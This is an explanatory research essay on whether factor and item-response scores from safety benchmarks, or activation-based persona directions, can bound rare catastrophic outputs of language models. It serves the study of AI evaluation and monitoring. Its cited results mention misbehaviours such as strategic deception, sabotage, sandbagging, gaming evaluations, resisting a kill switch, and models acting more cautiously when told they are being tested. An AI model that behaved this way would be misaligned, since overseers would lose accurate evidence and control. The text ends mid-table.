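# Whether latent factor scores can bound rare catastrophic outputs of language models

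## What a factor score and a tail probability each measure

Language models sometimes flatter users, invent sources, help with fraud and, very rarely, write something that endorses violence. A factor score summarises many kinds of misbehaviour in one number that places a model relative to other models. A tail probability is the frequency of one specified extreme output, such as an answer that endorses mass killing, under specified conditions of use. Developers can compute factor scores from test results they already have, but safety guarantees concern tail probabilities, which take a lot of work to measure because the event is so rare. Developers could avoid much of that work if a low factor score implied a low tail probability.

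### The one-factor model

Factor analysis explains correlations among many measured variables by a few unobserved ones. It began in 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who got good grades in one subject tended to get good grades in others, and proposed that a single hidden variable, "general intelligence", explained this. In AI safety, researchers use factor analysis to explain correlations between kinds of misbehaviour across language models.

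With a single factor, the equation is

behaviour = loading × factor + unique part

or, for language model $m$ and behaviour $j$,

$$x_{mj} = \lambda_j F_m + u_{mj}.$$

Here $x_{mj}$ is how much of misbehaviour $j$ model $m$ showed in testing, rescaled so that the tested models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The factor score $F_m$ has the same scale. On these scales, the loading $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between the behaviour and the factor. The unique part $u_{mj}$ is the remainder, which consists of measurement noise and anything specific to that behaviour.

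The equation constrains the data only because we assume that the unique parts correlate neither with the factor nor with one another. Two behaviours then correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Real data seldom fit this model exactly, so Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, add many small unmodelled factors to the data they simulate.

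An invented example with three misbehaviours shows the arithmetic.

| Misbehaviour | Loading | Variance due to the factor | Variance of the unique part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Inventing sources | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Helping with scams | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Flattery and invented sources should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, flattery and scams at 0.54, and invented sources and scams at 0.48. An analyst has only the correlations from ordinary test results and works backward to find loadings that reproduce them. For example, the square of the flattery loading is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81.

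Three behaviours give three correlations for three unknown loadings, so the fit in this example doesn't test the factor model. With seven behaviours, there are 21 correlations for seven loadings, so the model can fail to fit. Spearman derived a condition that any four variables must meet if a single factor explains their correlations. He found that the school grades he studied roughly met it once he excluded music, and concluded that general intelligence must exist. The lecture chapter *Factor Analysis* (2013) calls this step a fallacy, because other statistical models imply the same pattern of correlations. A one-factor model can therefore fit well even if no single thing inside language models produces the misbehaviour.

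A factor score also leaves much uncertainty about any one behaviour. Suppose a model scores −2 in the invented example. Its expected level of scam assistance is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, well below average, but the unique part has a standard deviation of 0.8. If unique parts follow a bell curve, about one in fifteen models with this score would still help with scams more than the average model does. The average also depends on which models were in the test, so adding a dozen worse ones would improve this model's score even though its behaviour had not changed.

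### Tail probability and scale

A chat assistant normally has no fixed answer to a prompt. It draws its answer piece by piece from probabilities, so that the same prompt can produce a thousand refusals and something else on the next attempt. The probability that the sampled answer to one fixed prompt is harmful is the query risk, a term from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A tail probability also takes in the variety of prompts. Write $D$ for a distribution of prompts, $M$ for the model and $J$ for a judge, which outputs 1 when an answer counts as the event and 0 otherwise. The tail probability is

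$$\Pr_{c \sim D,\; y \sim M(\cdot \mid c)}\left[J(y) = 1\right],$$

the chance that a prompt $c$ drawn from $D$ leads to an answer $y$ that the judge flags. It equals the average query risk over prompts from $D$.

Very small values matter because models answer so many prompts. At one event per million answers, a model that gives ten million answers a day produces ten events a day on average. If the answers are independent, a day without any event comes about once in 22,000 days. At a million answers a day the expected number is one, and the chance of at least one event is about 63%. (A footnote in Angell and colleagues' paper equates these two figures, which is accurate only when the rate times the volume is far below one.)

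A tester using plain sampling needs about three million answers, none of them catastrophic, to show with 95% confidence that the rate of catastrophic answers is below one in a million. A person or an automated grader has to judge each answer.

Low-probability estimation is the search for ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs with less computation than naive sampling needs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, posed the problem for language models, though other researchers had earlier estimated rare failures in computer vision. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training typically maximises average performance, which can leave rare disasters uncontrolled. Its example is an engineering assistant that must never propose a doomsday device. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* formally defines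 the task as efficiently estimating how often a model's outputs have a computable yes-or-no property, given a distribution of inputs, even when naive sampling would never turn up a case. ARC's first experiments used language models of one to four layers and estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) came out, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Some of the methods sample from an altered distribution in which the event is common and then correct for the alteration, while others extrapolate from the model's internal activations and need no example of the event.

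### What makes a claim checkable

"This model endorses mass killing in fewer than one answer in a million" sounds precise, yet nobody could check it as it stands.

Measuring a tail probability first requires a definition of the event. The same sentence may appear in a villain's speech in a short story, a quotation in a history essay or a sarcastic aside, so wording alone doesn't settle whether an output counts. In practice, the event is defined by the verdict of a judge, usually another language model with fixed instructions. In ARC's example, a model "writes buggy code" if GPT-4, given the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its reply with YES. If the judge returns a grade, the definition must also include a cut-off. Angell and colleagues use a judge with five grades from 0 to 1 and count an answer as harmful at 0.75 or above.

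When catastrophic outputs are rare, a judge's false alarms can far outnumber them. If one answer in a million is catastrophic, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 raises about 100 false alarms for each true event. Judges can also miss true events. ARC points out that some estimate is still possible if the judge has a small chance of recognising each catastrophe, but that catastrophic outputs it can never recognise go uncounted.

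A tail probability depends on the distribution of prompts and is undefined unless that distribution is stated. Everyday requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas will give a far lower rate of catastrophic outputs than prompts from people who are trying to provoke the model. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasings of a request can change its query risk by several orders of magnitude.

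Query risk also depends on how answers are sampled. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely next word, so each prompt has one answer and a query risk of either 0 or 1. At temperature 1.0, it chooses each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 313 harmful requests. When the model gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, 74% did so at least once. A claim established at temperature zero therefore does not carry over to a product that samples its answers.

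The target probability should follow from the volume of use and the number of events someone is willing to tolerate. At ten million answers a day, one event a year is about one in 3.7 billion answers, so "one in a million" is a lenient target for an output this grave.

A claim can concern the average prompt, the worst of $n$ prompts, or every prompt, and the differences are large. Imagine that one prompt in 100,000 has a query risk of 10% and all the others have none. The average is one in a million. For the worst of $n$ prompts, Angell and colleagues give the probability that the highest query risk exceeds a threshold $\tau$ as

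$$1 - \Pr_{c \sim D}\left[Q(c) \le \tau\right]^n,$$

where $Q(c)$ is the query risk of prompt $c$. With a threshold of 5% and a million prompts, this comes to more than 99.99%: someone will almost certainly send one of the bad prompts. A claim that every prompt stays at or below one in a million would be wrong by a factor of 100,000, even though the average is exactly on target.

Claims about a tail probability also differ in strength. An estimate is a best guess, a confidence bound is a limit that holds with a stated level of confidence, and a proof gives a limit that is certain if its premises are true. Three million harmless answers in a row give an estimate of zero, which is not credible, and a 95% upper bound of about one in a million, which is useful if the test prompts came from the right distribution. Even when the event occurs in testing, the interval can be wide. Ten harmful answers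 among 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001 and a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Proofs are available for some narrow events. For example, if a filter that deletes a particular word from every answer runs as written, the probability of that word appearing is zero. No such filter exists for "endorses mass killing", because an endorsement can be worded in endlessly many ways.

### From a low score to a one-in-a-million claim

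Consider a developer who has put a new model, Model A, through a set of ordinary safety tests together with a few dozen other models. The analysis yields a harm factor, on which a higher score means more misbehaviour of many kinds. Model A scores two standard deviations below the average of the tested models. The developer infers that Model A endorses mass killing in fewer than one answer in a million. Spelled out, the claim looks like this:

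| Part of the claim | Model A |
|---|---|
| Event | An answer that endorses killing large numbers of people; fiction and quotation do not count |
| Judge | A second language model with fixed instructions |
| Prompts | The everyday traffic of a chat assistant |
| Sampling | One answer per prompt at temperature 1.0 |
| Target probability | Below one in a million answers |
| Scope | The average prompt |
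| Strength | Not stated |

The blank in the last row matters because the developer would want at least a confidence bound to justify a release on these grounds. A best guess would be enough to decide which of several models to examine first.

Misbehaviours tend to occur together, so a single disposition may account for much of what can be tested and perhaps also for what is too rare to test. A factor score that measures this disposition takes little computation once the test results exist. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found a general factor: models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with self-preservation as the notable exception. They score good behaviour, so their scale runs opposite to a harm factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) likewise reports a single dominant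 factor in a multilingual test of refusals. Some researchers have also found directions in a model's internal activations along which a harmful character becomes stronger. These "persona directions" make a common cause easier to picture.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance between models and fitted poorly. Even if it fitted better, its loadings would come only from behaviours that the tests bring out. The researchers took one answer per question at temperature zero and removed every question on which the models did not differ, because a constant correlates with nothing. If every tested model declines to endorse mass killing, the question about it is removed, and the behaviour has no loading and an unknown unique part. ARC raises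 a related worry that, inside a model, a feature representing lethality could be informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing what the model does on typical inputs.

If scores follow a bell curve, a score two standard deviations below average puts Model A in roughly the lowest 2% of models, but that is not a share of its answers. Suppose Model A endorses mass killing once in a billion answers, and a second model, identical in every tested habit, does so once in 100,000. On a test of about 5,000 questions, roughly the size of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' collection, the second model has a 95% chance of showing no such answer, even if the test prompts provoke it at its usual rate. Both models would then get the same factor score. At ten million answers a day, Model A would endorse mass killing about once every hundred days, while the second model would do so about a hundred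 times a day.

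## Scoring models by factor analysis of safety tests

Model A's harm score comes from its row in a table of test results. Each row is a language model, each column is a test question or a behaviour, and each cell records how the model did. The harm factor summarises how the columns vary together across models.

### From test answers to a score

Petrova and Burden filled such a table from 904 scripted conversations, each testing one of 37 behaviours. In many of them, the user pressures the model over several turns. For example, one user wants help polishing the finances of a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user mentions past fundraising and a co-founder who approves of the numbers. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation from 1 (the model did exactly what the test was designed to detect) to 5 (exemplary). To check the judge, five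 people graded each of 50 conversations, and their average grades correlated with the judge's at 0.84.

The researchers then found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 37 behaviours that captures the most variation between models. It is much like a factor, except that it also includes some of the variation unique to each behaviour. A model's value on this component is a general alignment score, which is a harm score with the sign reversed.

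Other studies work with passes and failures on single questions. A straight-line equation suits these badly, because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses an S-shaped curve instead. In its two-parameter model, the probability that model $m$ answers question $j$ safely is

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

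Here $\theta_m$ is the model's latent safety, so Model A's harm score of −2 becomes $\theta = 2$. The difficulty $b_j$ is the level of latent safety at which a model answers the question safely half the time. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how steeply the curve rises at that point and corresponds to a factor loading. On a question with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of −1, an average model answers safely 82% of the time and Model A 99% of the time.

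Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate all of these quantities from the models' answers. They assume that latent safety follows a bell curve across models and search for the difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most probable. They then compute the most probable $\theta$ for each model from its own answers. Unlike a pass rate, $\theta$ stays on one scale when models answer different questions, because the calculation accounts for each question's difficulty.

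The method needs many test-takers. Human tests often have thousands, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192 models for more than 5,000 questions. They split the models into two halves, fitted the curves to each half, and picked the 25 questions that discriminated best in one half. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, those questions kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised this to 76%. Model A's developer has only a few dozen models, so it should expect less stable results.

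### Deciding how many factors to keep

An analyst can always extract more factors, so they need a rule for when to stop. Most rules start from eigenvalues. With 37 standardised behaviours, there are 37 units of variance to explain, and a component's eigenvalue is the number of units it explains. Petrova and Burden's first component had an eigenvalue of 22.28, so it explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%.

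Random numbers also produce some components that are larger than others. To allow for this in parallel analysis, the analyst generates many random tables of the same size, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the corresponding random ones. For Petrova and Burden, the threshold was 5.34, or 14% of the variance. With 24 models, noise alone can produce a component that large. Only the first component exceeded the threshold, so they kept one.

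Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that parallel analysis of principal components tends to keep too few components. This may be because the first component here accounts for 22.28 units of variance, leaving 14.72 for all the others, whereas the full 37 units are divided among the components of each random table. A real second factor of moderate size could easily miss the threshold as a result.

Fit indices measure how closely a model with a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit, and the comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which no variables correlate. Analysts conventionally want an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI above 0.95.

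Fonseca Rivera and colleagues computed a latent score for each of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks, then factor-analysed the scores. The one-factor solution had an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% of the variance with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97. No solution met the conventional RMSEA threshold. Parallel analysis retained three factors when based on factor analysis and two when based on principal components. The researchers firmly conclude only that there are at least two factors, and they use the three-factor solution for description.

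### One factor or several

The behaviours in Petrova and Burden's table strongly tend to vary together. Across pairs of behaviours, 95.3% of correlations were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. Of the 37 loadings, 36 were positive, and strategic deception had a loading of 0.963.

The exception was self-preservation, with a loading of −0.113. Petrova and Burden read this as a sign that models with high general scores are less inclined to preserve themselves. Their rubric implies the reverse. It gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping a kill switch, so a negative loading means that models with better general scores did slightly worse. But with 24 models, the 95% interval for the loading runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the safest reading is that the general score does not predict self-preservation. Model A's developer therefore already has one example of a serious behaviour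 that the score does not cover.

The general score also had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of capability benchmarks, across the 19 models that have a value on the index. Capability thus statistically accounts for about half of the variance in the score. Some of Model A's good result could come from understanding the test scenarios better than other models do, rather than from being less disposed to cause harm.

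Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' three factors are refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strict models refuse harmful requests on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose scores correlate at 0.89, but they also tend to refuse harmless requests that merely look harmful. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm at 0.65. Some safety benchmarks are negatively correlated with each other. For example, latent scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, correlate at −0.56 with scores on a benchmark of stylistically disguised harmful requests.

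The meaning of Model A's harm score therefore depends on which tests went into it. If they were mostly refusal tests, a low score means that the model readily declines dubious requests. Everyday traffic contains few such requests, and the model could endorse mass killing in a conversation with nothing to refuse.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the factor structure of HarmBench. They used the answers of 81 language models to 398 questions from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford University. They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted statistical models with different numbers of factors to the rest, and measured how well each predicted the hidden answers. The best one-factor model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A model with separate factors for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests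 for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258.

The copyright questions may explain the second factor, because whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training. When Stewart and colleagues removed those questions, two factors still beat one in all five random splits, but only by 0.278 to 0.293.

They also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same overall refusal score. On 13 questions, one developer's models passed significantly more often than the other's. When the researchers matched models separately on each type of request, only one question still showed a significant difference. This is consistent with the idea that models with the same overall score can differ in how they handle each type of request, although the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. Two models with Model A's score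 could likewise have quite different weaknesses.

| Study | Models | What the columns cover | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviours, from deception to privacy | One |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | 61 configurations of 16 models | Refusal of harmful requests in ten languages | One, but borderline on a second benchmark |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Eight benchmarks, including needless refusal and truthfulness | At least two, probably three |
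| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | 398 HarmBench questions | More than one |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests cover. The multilingual study used only harmful requests, so its single factor means that models that refuse one kind usually refuse others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added harmless requests and factual questions and found extra factors. Petrova and Burden cover a wide range but have no separate score for needless refusal, so it could not emerge as a separate factor.

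Noise also lowers the share of variance that the first component explains. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* simulates a case in which one factor drives all the answers. With one answer per prompt, the first component explained only 24% of the variance. Averaging ten answers per prompt raised this to 73%, and averaging 30 raised it above 85%, though the underlying structure stayed the same. Petrova and Burden's 60% and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 47% are not comparable as measures of how unified safety is, because the two teams averaged over different amounts of material.

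Including one model family that does worse on almost everything will also raise the correlations between all kinds of harm. The 61 configurations in the multilingual study are 16 models run at up to four temperature settings, and 16 of the configurations are from xAI's Grok family. Some Grok configurations gave harmful answers to 28% of the prompts, while no GPT, Claude or DeepSeek configuration exceeded 7%.

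The studies also differ in how they decide the number of factors. The multilingual study accepts a single factor if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second. The ratio was 7.37 on its main benchmark and 3.31 on the other. This rule shows that one factor dominates, but further factors can still improve prediction, and Stewart and colleagues test whether they do. In their data, the factors for direct and embedded requests correlate at 0.785, so a single score would rank models reasonably well on both.

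A dominant factor is enough if the developer only wants to rank models. The claim about Model A is harder to support, because a rare and extreme behaviour might depend on one of the smaller factors that the developer can leave out when ranking models.

### Predicting a behaviour that nobody tested

Petrova and Burden suggest that a general alignment score might predict how a model performs on untested behaviours. They mention the idea in only one sentence, but their data support a stronger argument for it.

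The behaviours that vary together in the table have little in common on the surface. For example, strategic deception, protecting private information and resisting long-term sabotage all have loadings above 0.92. A shared topic or wording is unlikely to explain the connection, so it may well extend to behaviours outside the test. If we treat the 37 behaviours as a sample from a much larger population, we can use their median loading, 0.81, for a new behaviour. A model with Model A's score should then be about 1.6 standard deviations safer than average on that behaviour. If the part of each score that the factor doesn't explain is normally distributed, only about one such model in 400 would be worse than average.

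There is also some direct evidence that latent scores carry over to new conditions. The multilingual study left out one language at a time and predicted which answers in that language would be safe. When one safe and one unsafe answer were compared at random, its model gave the safe answer the higher predicted safety 87.5% of the time. Predictions based on each language's past failure rates did no better than chance. However, the prompts were translations of ones the researchers had used to fit the model, so this tests new languages rather than new behaviours. Petrova and Burden could have hidden one behaviour at a time and predicted it from the others, but they report no such test.

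The argument depends heavily on why the behaviours go together. One explanation is a common disposition inside the models. Another, which Petrova and Burden acknowledge, is that developers apply similar training to many behaviours at once. A developer that trains carefully against deception probably also trains carefully against privacy leaks. If training is the explanation, the score measures how thorough that training was and should predict behaviour well in the situations it covered. Developers surely train against endorsing mass killing. But the score would predict behaviour poorly in unusual situations that nobody thought of, where a well-trained model's rare failures are likely to occur.

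The units are also a problem, because "1.6 standard deviations safer than average" describes average grades among the tested models. To convert it into a rate of endorsing mass killing per million answers, the developer would need to know the average model's rate and how that rate varies with grades.

The prediction also assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated a violation of this assumption by adding an instruction that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every question, it raised latent safety by a median of 1.69, which is most of the distance between an average model and Model A. The standard deviation across models is about one on this scale.

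A check for improbable answer patterns caught only 35% of these runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary safe one. Comparing each model with its own earlier score caught 84%, but this can't be done for Model A, which is new and has no earlier score.

### Questions that every model passes

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut 5,255 questions to 5,067 by removing those with no valid answers or no variation. Petrova and Burden dropped 27 conversations in which every model received the same grade. Stewart and colleagues set aside three datasets because almost every model passed almost every question.

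*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks and discarded questions whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. With at most 82 models, a single failure raises a question's variance above 0.01, so this rule too removes only the questions on which all models agreed.

Removing questions that every model passes is sound practice for ranking models. The two-parameter model has no best estimate of such a question's difficulty, because lower values always fit better. Take a question about mass killing with a discrimination of 1.5. If its difficulty is −5, there is a 98% chance that forty average models answering once each will all pass. If its difficulty is −10, they are practically certain to pass. The developer would see the same forty passes either way, but Model A would fail once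 in 36,000 answers in the first case and once in 66 million in the second. Both figures assume that the curve keeps its shape so far from the data.

Efforts to make testing cheaper push further in the same direction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions can stand in for some entire benchmarks, which cuts the cost by 97–99%. The selection favours questions with high information, defined as

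$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big),$$

where $P_j(\theta)$ is the probability of a safe answer. For a given discrimination, information peaks when a model is equally likely to pass or fail. A question that the model fails once in a million attempts carries 250,000 times less information than that, so an efficient test would never ask it.

Model A's score therefore contains no evidence from the question its developer cares most about. If the developer analyses the passes separately, they provide only weak evidence, because forty passes, one from each model, are compatible with an average failure rate of up to 7%.

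The developer might add a deliberately corrupted model to the pool so that at least one model fails the question. The loading would then depend entirely on that model. In a pool of forty, the question would correlate with the harm score at 0.48 if the corrupted model's harm score were three standard deviations above average, and at zero if its score were average. The developer would learn nothing in either case about how the other 39 models differ.

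### Behaviours near the ceiling

Some behaviours remain after constant questions are removed, but models can differ only slightly on them. These behaviours tend to have weak loadings in Petrova and Burden's results.

| Behaviour tested | Average grade | Gap between best and worst model | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 2.96 | 3.68 | 0.963 |
| Long-term sabotage | 3.12 | 3.68 | 0.928 |
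| Flattering the user | 3.07 | 2.44 | 0.885 |
| Producing harmful content | 4.65 | 1.00 | 0.663 |
| Favouring itself | 4.58 | 0.74 | 0.496 |
| Accepting correction | 4.60 | 0.72 | 0.468 |
| Gaming evaluations | 4.83 | 0.60 | 0.365 |

The average score for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is also close to the maximum. Its loading of 0.232 is the lowest of the positive ones, so the general score accounts for only about 5% of the variance in models' sandbagging scores.

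When models score near the ceiling on a test, its loading may be weak because the behaviour is separate from the factor, or because real differences between models are so small that judging errors and chance make up most of the measured variation. In the second case, the true link to the factor could still be strong. For noise alone to shrink a true loading of 0.9 to the 0.232 found for sandbagging, it would have to account for about 93% of the measured differences between models. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

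For Model A, the practical result is the same under both. If a behaviour has a loading of 0.232, a model with Model A's score should be about half a standard deviation safer than average, and nearly one in three such models would be worse than average. The earlier figure, for a behaviour with the median loading, was one in 400. That figure is too optimistic for endorsing mass killing, because this behaviour is much closer to the ceiling than sandbagging is.

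Spagliardi and colleagues show that a latent score can still separate models that look almost perfect. On Anthropic's red-team benchmark of 1,000 hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models answered more than 95% of the prompts safely, but their latent scores ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The latent scale shows the difference between a model with 43 harmful answers and a model with one more clearly than their safe-answer rates of 95.7% and 99.9% do. But the separation comes from failures that happen between once in 23 prompts and once in 1,000, far more often than the failures at issue for Model A. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that the questions' difficulties and discriminations depend on the pool of models tested.

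### Differences between models and variation within one

Factor analysis of a table of models describes how models differ from one another. The claim about Model A concerns how often one model's answers depart from its usual behaviour. Psychologists face the same gap when they study groups of people and want to draw conclusions about individuals. *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, a paper on clinical data, credits Peter Molenaar with apparently being the first to connect this problem to ergodicity, a concept from physics that concerns when facts about a collection also hold for its members. (The paper notes that measurement theorists had long known of the problem itself.)

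*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* quotes two conditions under which analyzing differences between people gives the same result as analyzing variation within each person. Everyone must follow the same dynamical laws, and each person's statistical characteristics must stay constant over time. If smoking met both conditions and 20% of a population smoked, each person would smoke for 20% of their life.

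Real data often violate these conditions. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports on people who did the same cognitive tasks daily for about half a year. The pattern of correlations within a person varied from one person to another and did not match the pattern between people. The parallel is close because general intelligence is itself a factor that describes differences between people.

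*Person, Population, Mechanism* summarises Fisher and colleagues' comparison of six samples. Fear and avoidance always correlated positively between people, but within some individuals they did not correlate, and within a few they correlated negatively. Those few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

A shared resource can make two activities correlate positively between people but negatively within each person, as *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* suggests for human performance. People with more spare time may both exercise more and read more, but any one person has less time to read when they exercise more.

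Language models nearly meet the condition of constancy over time. If the weights do not change and every conversation starts afresh, the probabilities stay the same. But providers sometimes change a model without renaming it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one service whose verdicts on TruthfulQA differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions, when they expected about 2%. The condition that all members follow the same laws is much harder to defend, because models differ in training data, size and safety training.

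The distinction is easy to state in symbols. Suppose a judge grades two behaviours, $j$ and $k$, in every conversation, and let $\mu_{mj}$ be model $m$'s average grade on behaviour $j$. Pooled over all conversations with all models, the covariance of the two grades splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k) = \mathrm{Cov}_m(\mu_{mj}, \mu_{mk}) + \mathrm{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k \mid m)\big].$$

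Between-model factor analysis estimates the association between behaviours across models, such as whether models that flatter more on average also help more with scams. ALDifferent association exists within a single model, where the conversations with flattery may also be the ones with scam assistance. Either association can be large when the other is zero. Safety benchmarks usually test different behaviours with different prompts, so their results contain no information about the within-model association, even if a tester collects many answers to each prompt.

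*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* comes closest to measuring variation within single models, because it collected ten answers to each prompt at several temperature settings. Two settings of the same model differed in latent safety by only 0.044 on average, while different models with similar failure rates differed by 0.465, so the score is a stable property of a model. Verdicts on individual answers were less stable. Agreement between settings of the same model on which answers were safe ranged from 0.48 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Configurations with higher latent safety also tended to receive more mixed verdicts on repeated answers to the same prompt (a correlation of 0.59), so a good score does not imply uniform answers.

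Model A could therefore have an excellent score and still slip into a harmful character in one conversation out of 100,000. A few thousand test questions would probably not reveal any of these slips. To study them, the developer needs a score for each answer, which a persona direction can provide.

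## Scoring a harmful persona from a model's activations

As a language model writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba that researchers often use in this field, has 48 layers, each with 5,120 numbers per token. If some pattern in these numbers accompanies villainous answers, a developer can measure how strongly the pattern appears in any single answer, and might catch Model A's rare slips that way.

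### Building a persona direction

If we treat the 5,120 numbers as coordinates, harmful answers tend to lie in a somewhat different region from harmless ones. A persona direction points from the harmless region to the harmful one. The simplest way to find it is to subtract one average from another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless answer, and computes

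$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar h_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right), \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Here $\bar h_i$ is the average activation over the tokens of an answer to prompt $i$, at one chosen layer, and $N$ is 50. Dividing $v$ by its length gives a unit vector. According to the paper, this direction may also reflect content or style. If the harmful answers were ruder, for instance, it would partly measure rudeness.

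The harmful examples can come from a model that already misbehaves or from an ordinary model playing a part. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to be evil and then to be kind, and took the difference in its activations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) also controls for the text of the answer. The model reads the same answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Any difference in activations must then come from the description. Nadaf keeps four directions for each subject area, which together form a subspace.

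A model that refuses to play a villain supplies no harmful examples from which to compute a direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the standard procedure produced no direction, although one from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. Model A's developer would probably have the same problem. If Model A never endorses mass killing on request, the developer has to get the direction from milder villainy or from another model.

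In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Their dictionary had 2.1 million directions, with 64 active per token. The autoencoder gets no labels, so researchers work out what a direction represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

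Wang and colleagues looked for directions related to misbehaviour by comparing GPT-4o before and after training on harmful data. They took the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most, intervened on each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misbehaviour. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around safety training) in which the user asks the model to adopt a persona.

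In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) started from a model's normal character instead. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and subtracted each model's average activation across the roles from its average when behaving normally. A high score on this "Assistant axis" means the model is behaving like its usual self, so the scale runs opposite to a harmful persona direction.

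### Scoring an answer

An answer's score is its projection onto the direction. In the notation above, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes it as

$$s(y) = \langle \bar h(y), \hat v \rangle,$$

which means multiplying each activation by the matching entry of $\hat v$ and adding up the results. Take an invented model with only two activations and the direction (0.6, 0.8). An answer with activations (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. An answer with activations (−2, 4) also scores 2.0, though it lies far from the other one. The score discards every difference that is at right angles to the direction. Even the full set of persona dimensions that Lu and colleagues found explains only 19–34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat answers.

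Averaging the score over tokens can hide a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer endorse a massacre, they get 2% of the weight in the average. The developer could also record the highest score of any token, but Wang and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest activation are often not the ones that show the misbehaviour.

Scores from different models are not directly comparable. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) had to rescale before comparing models because the typical size of activations varied about 80-fold between them. A score needs reference points, such as the scores of known harmful and harmless answers from the same model.

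Suppose Model A's developer scores 10,000 everyday answers, and all of them score close to the harmless examples. The implications for safety depend on which of three claims about the score is true.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Raising the score causes harm | Push activations along the direction and count harmful answers |
| Higher average scores go with more harm on average | Compare scores and rates of harm across many models or conversations |
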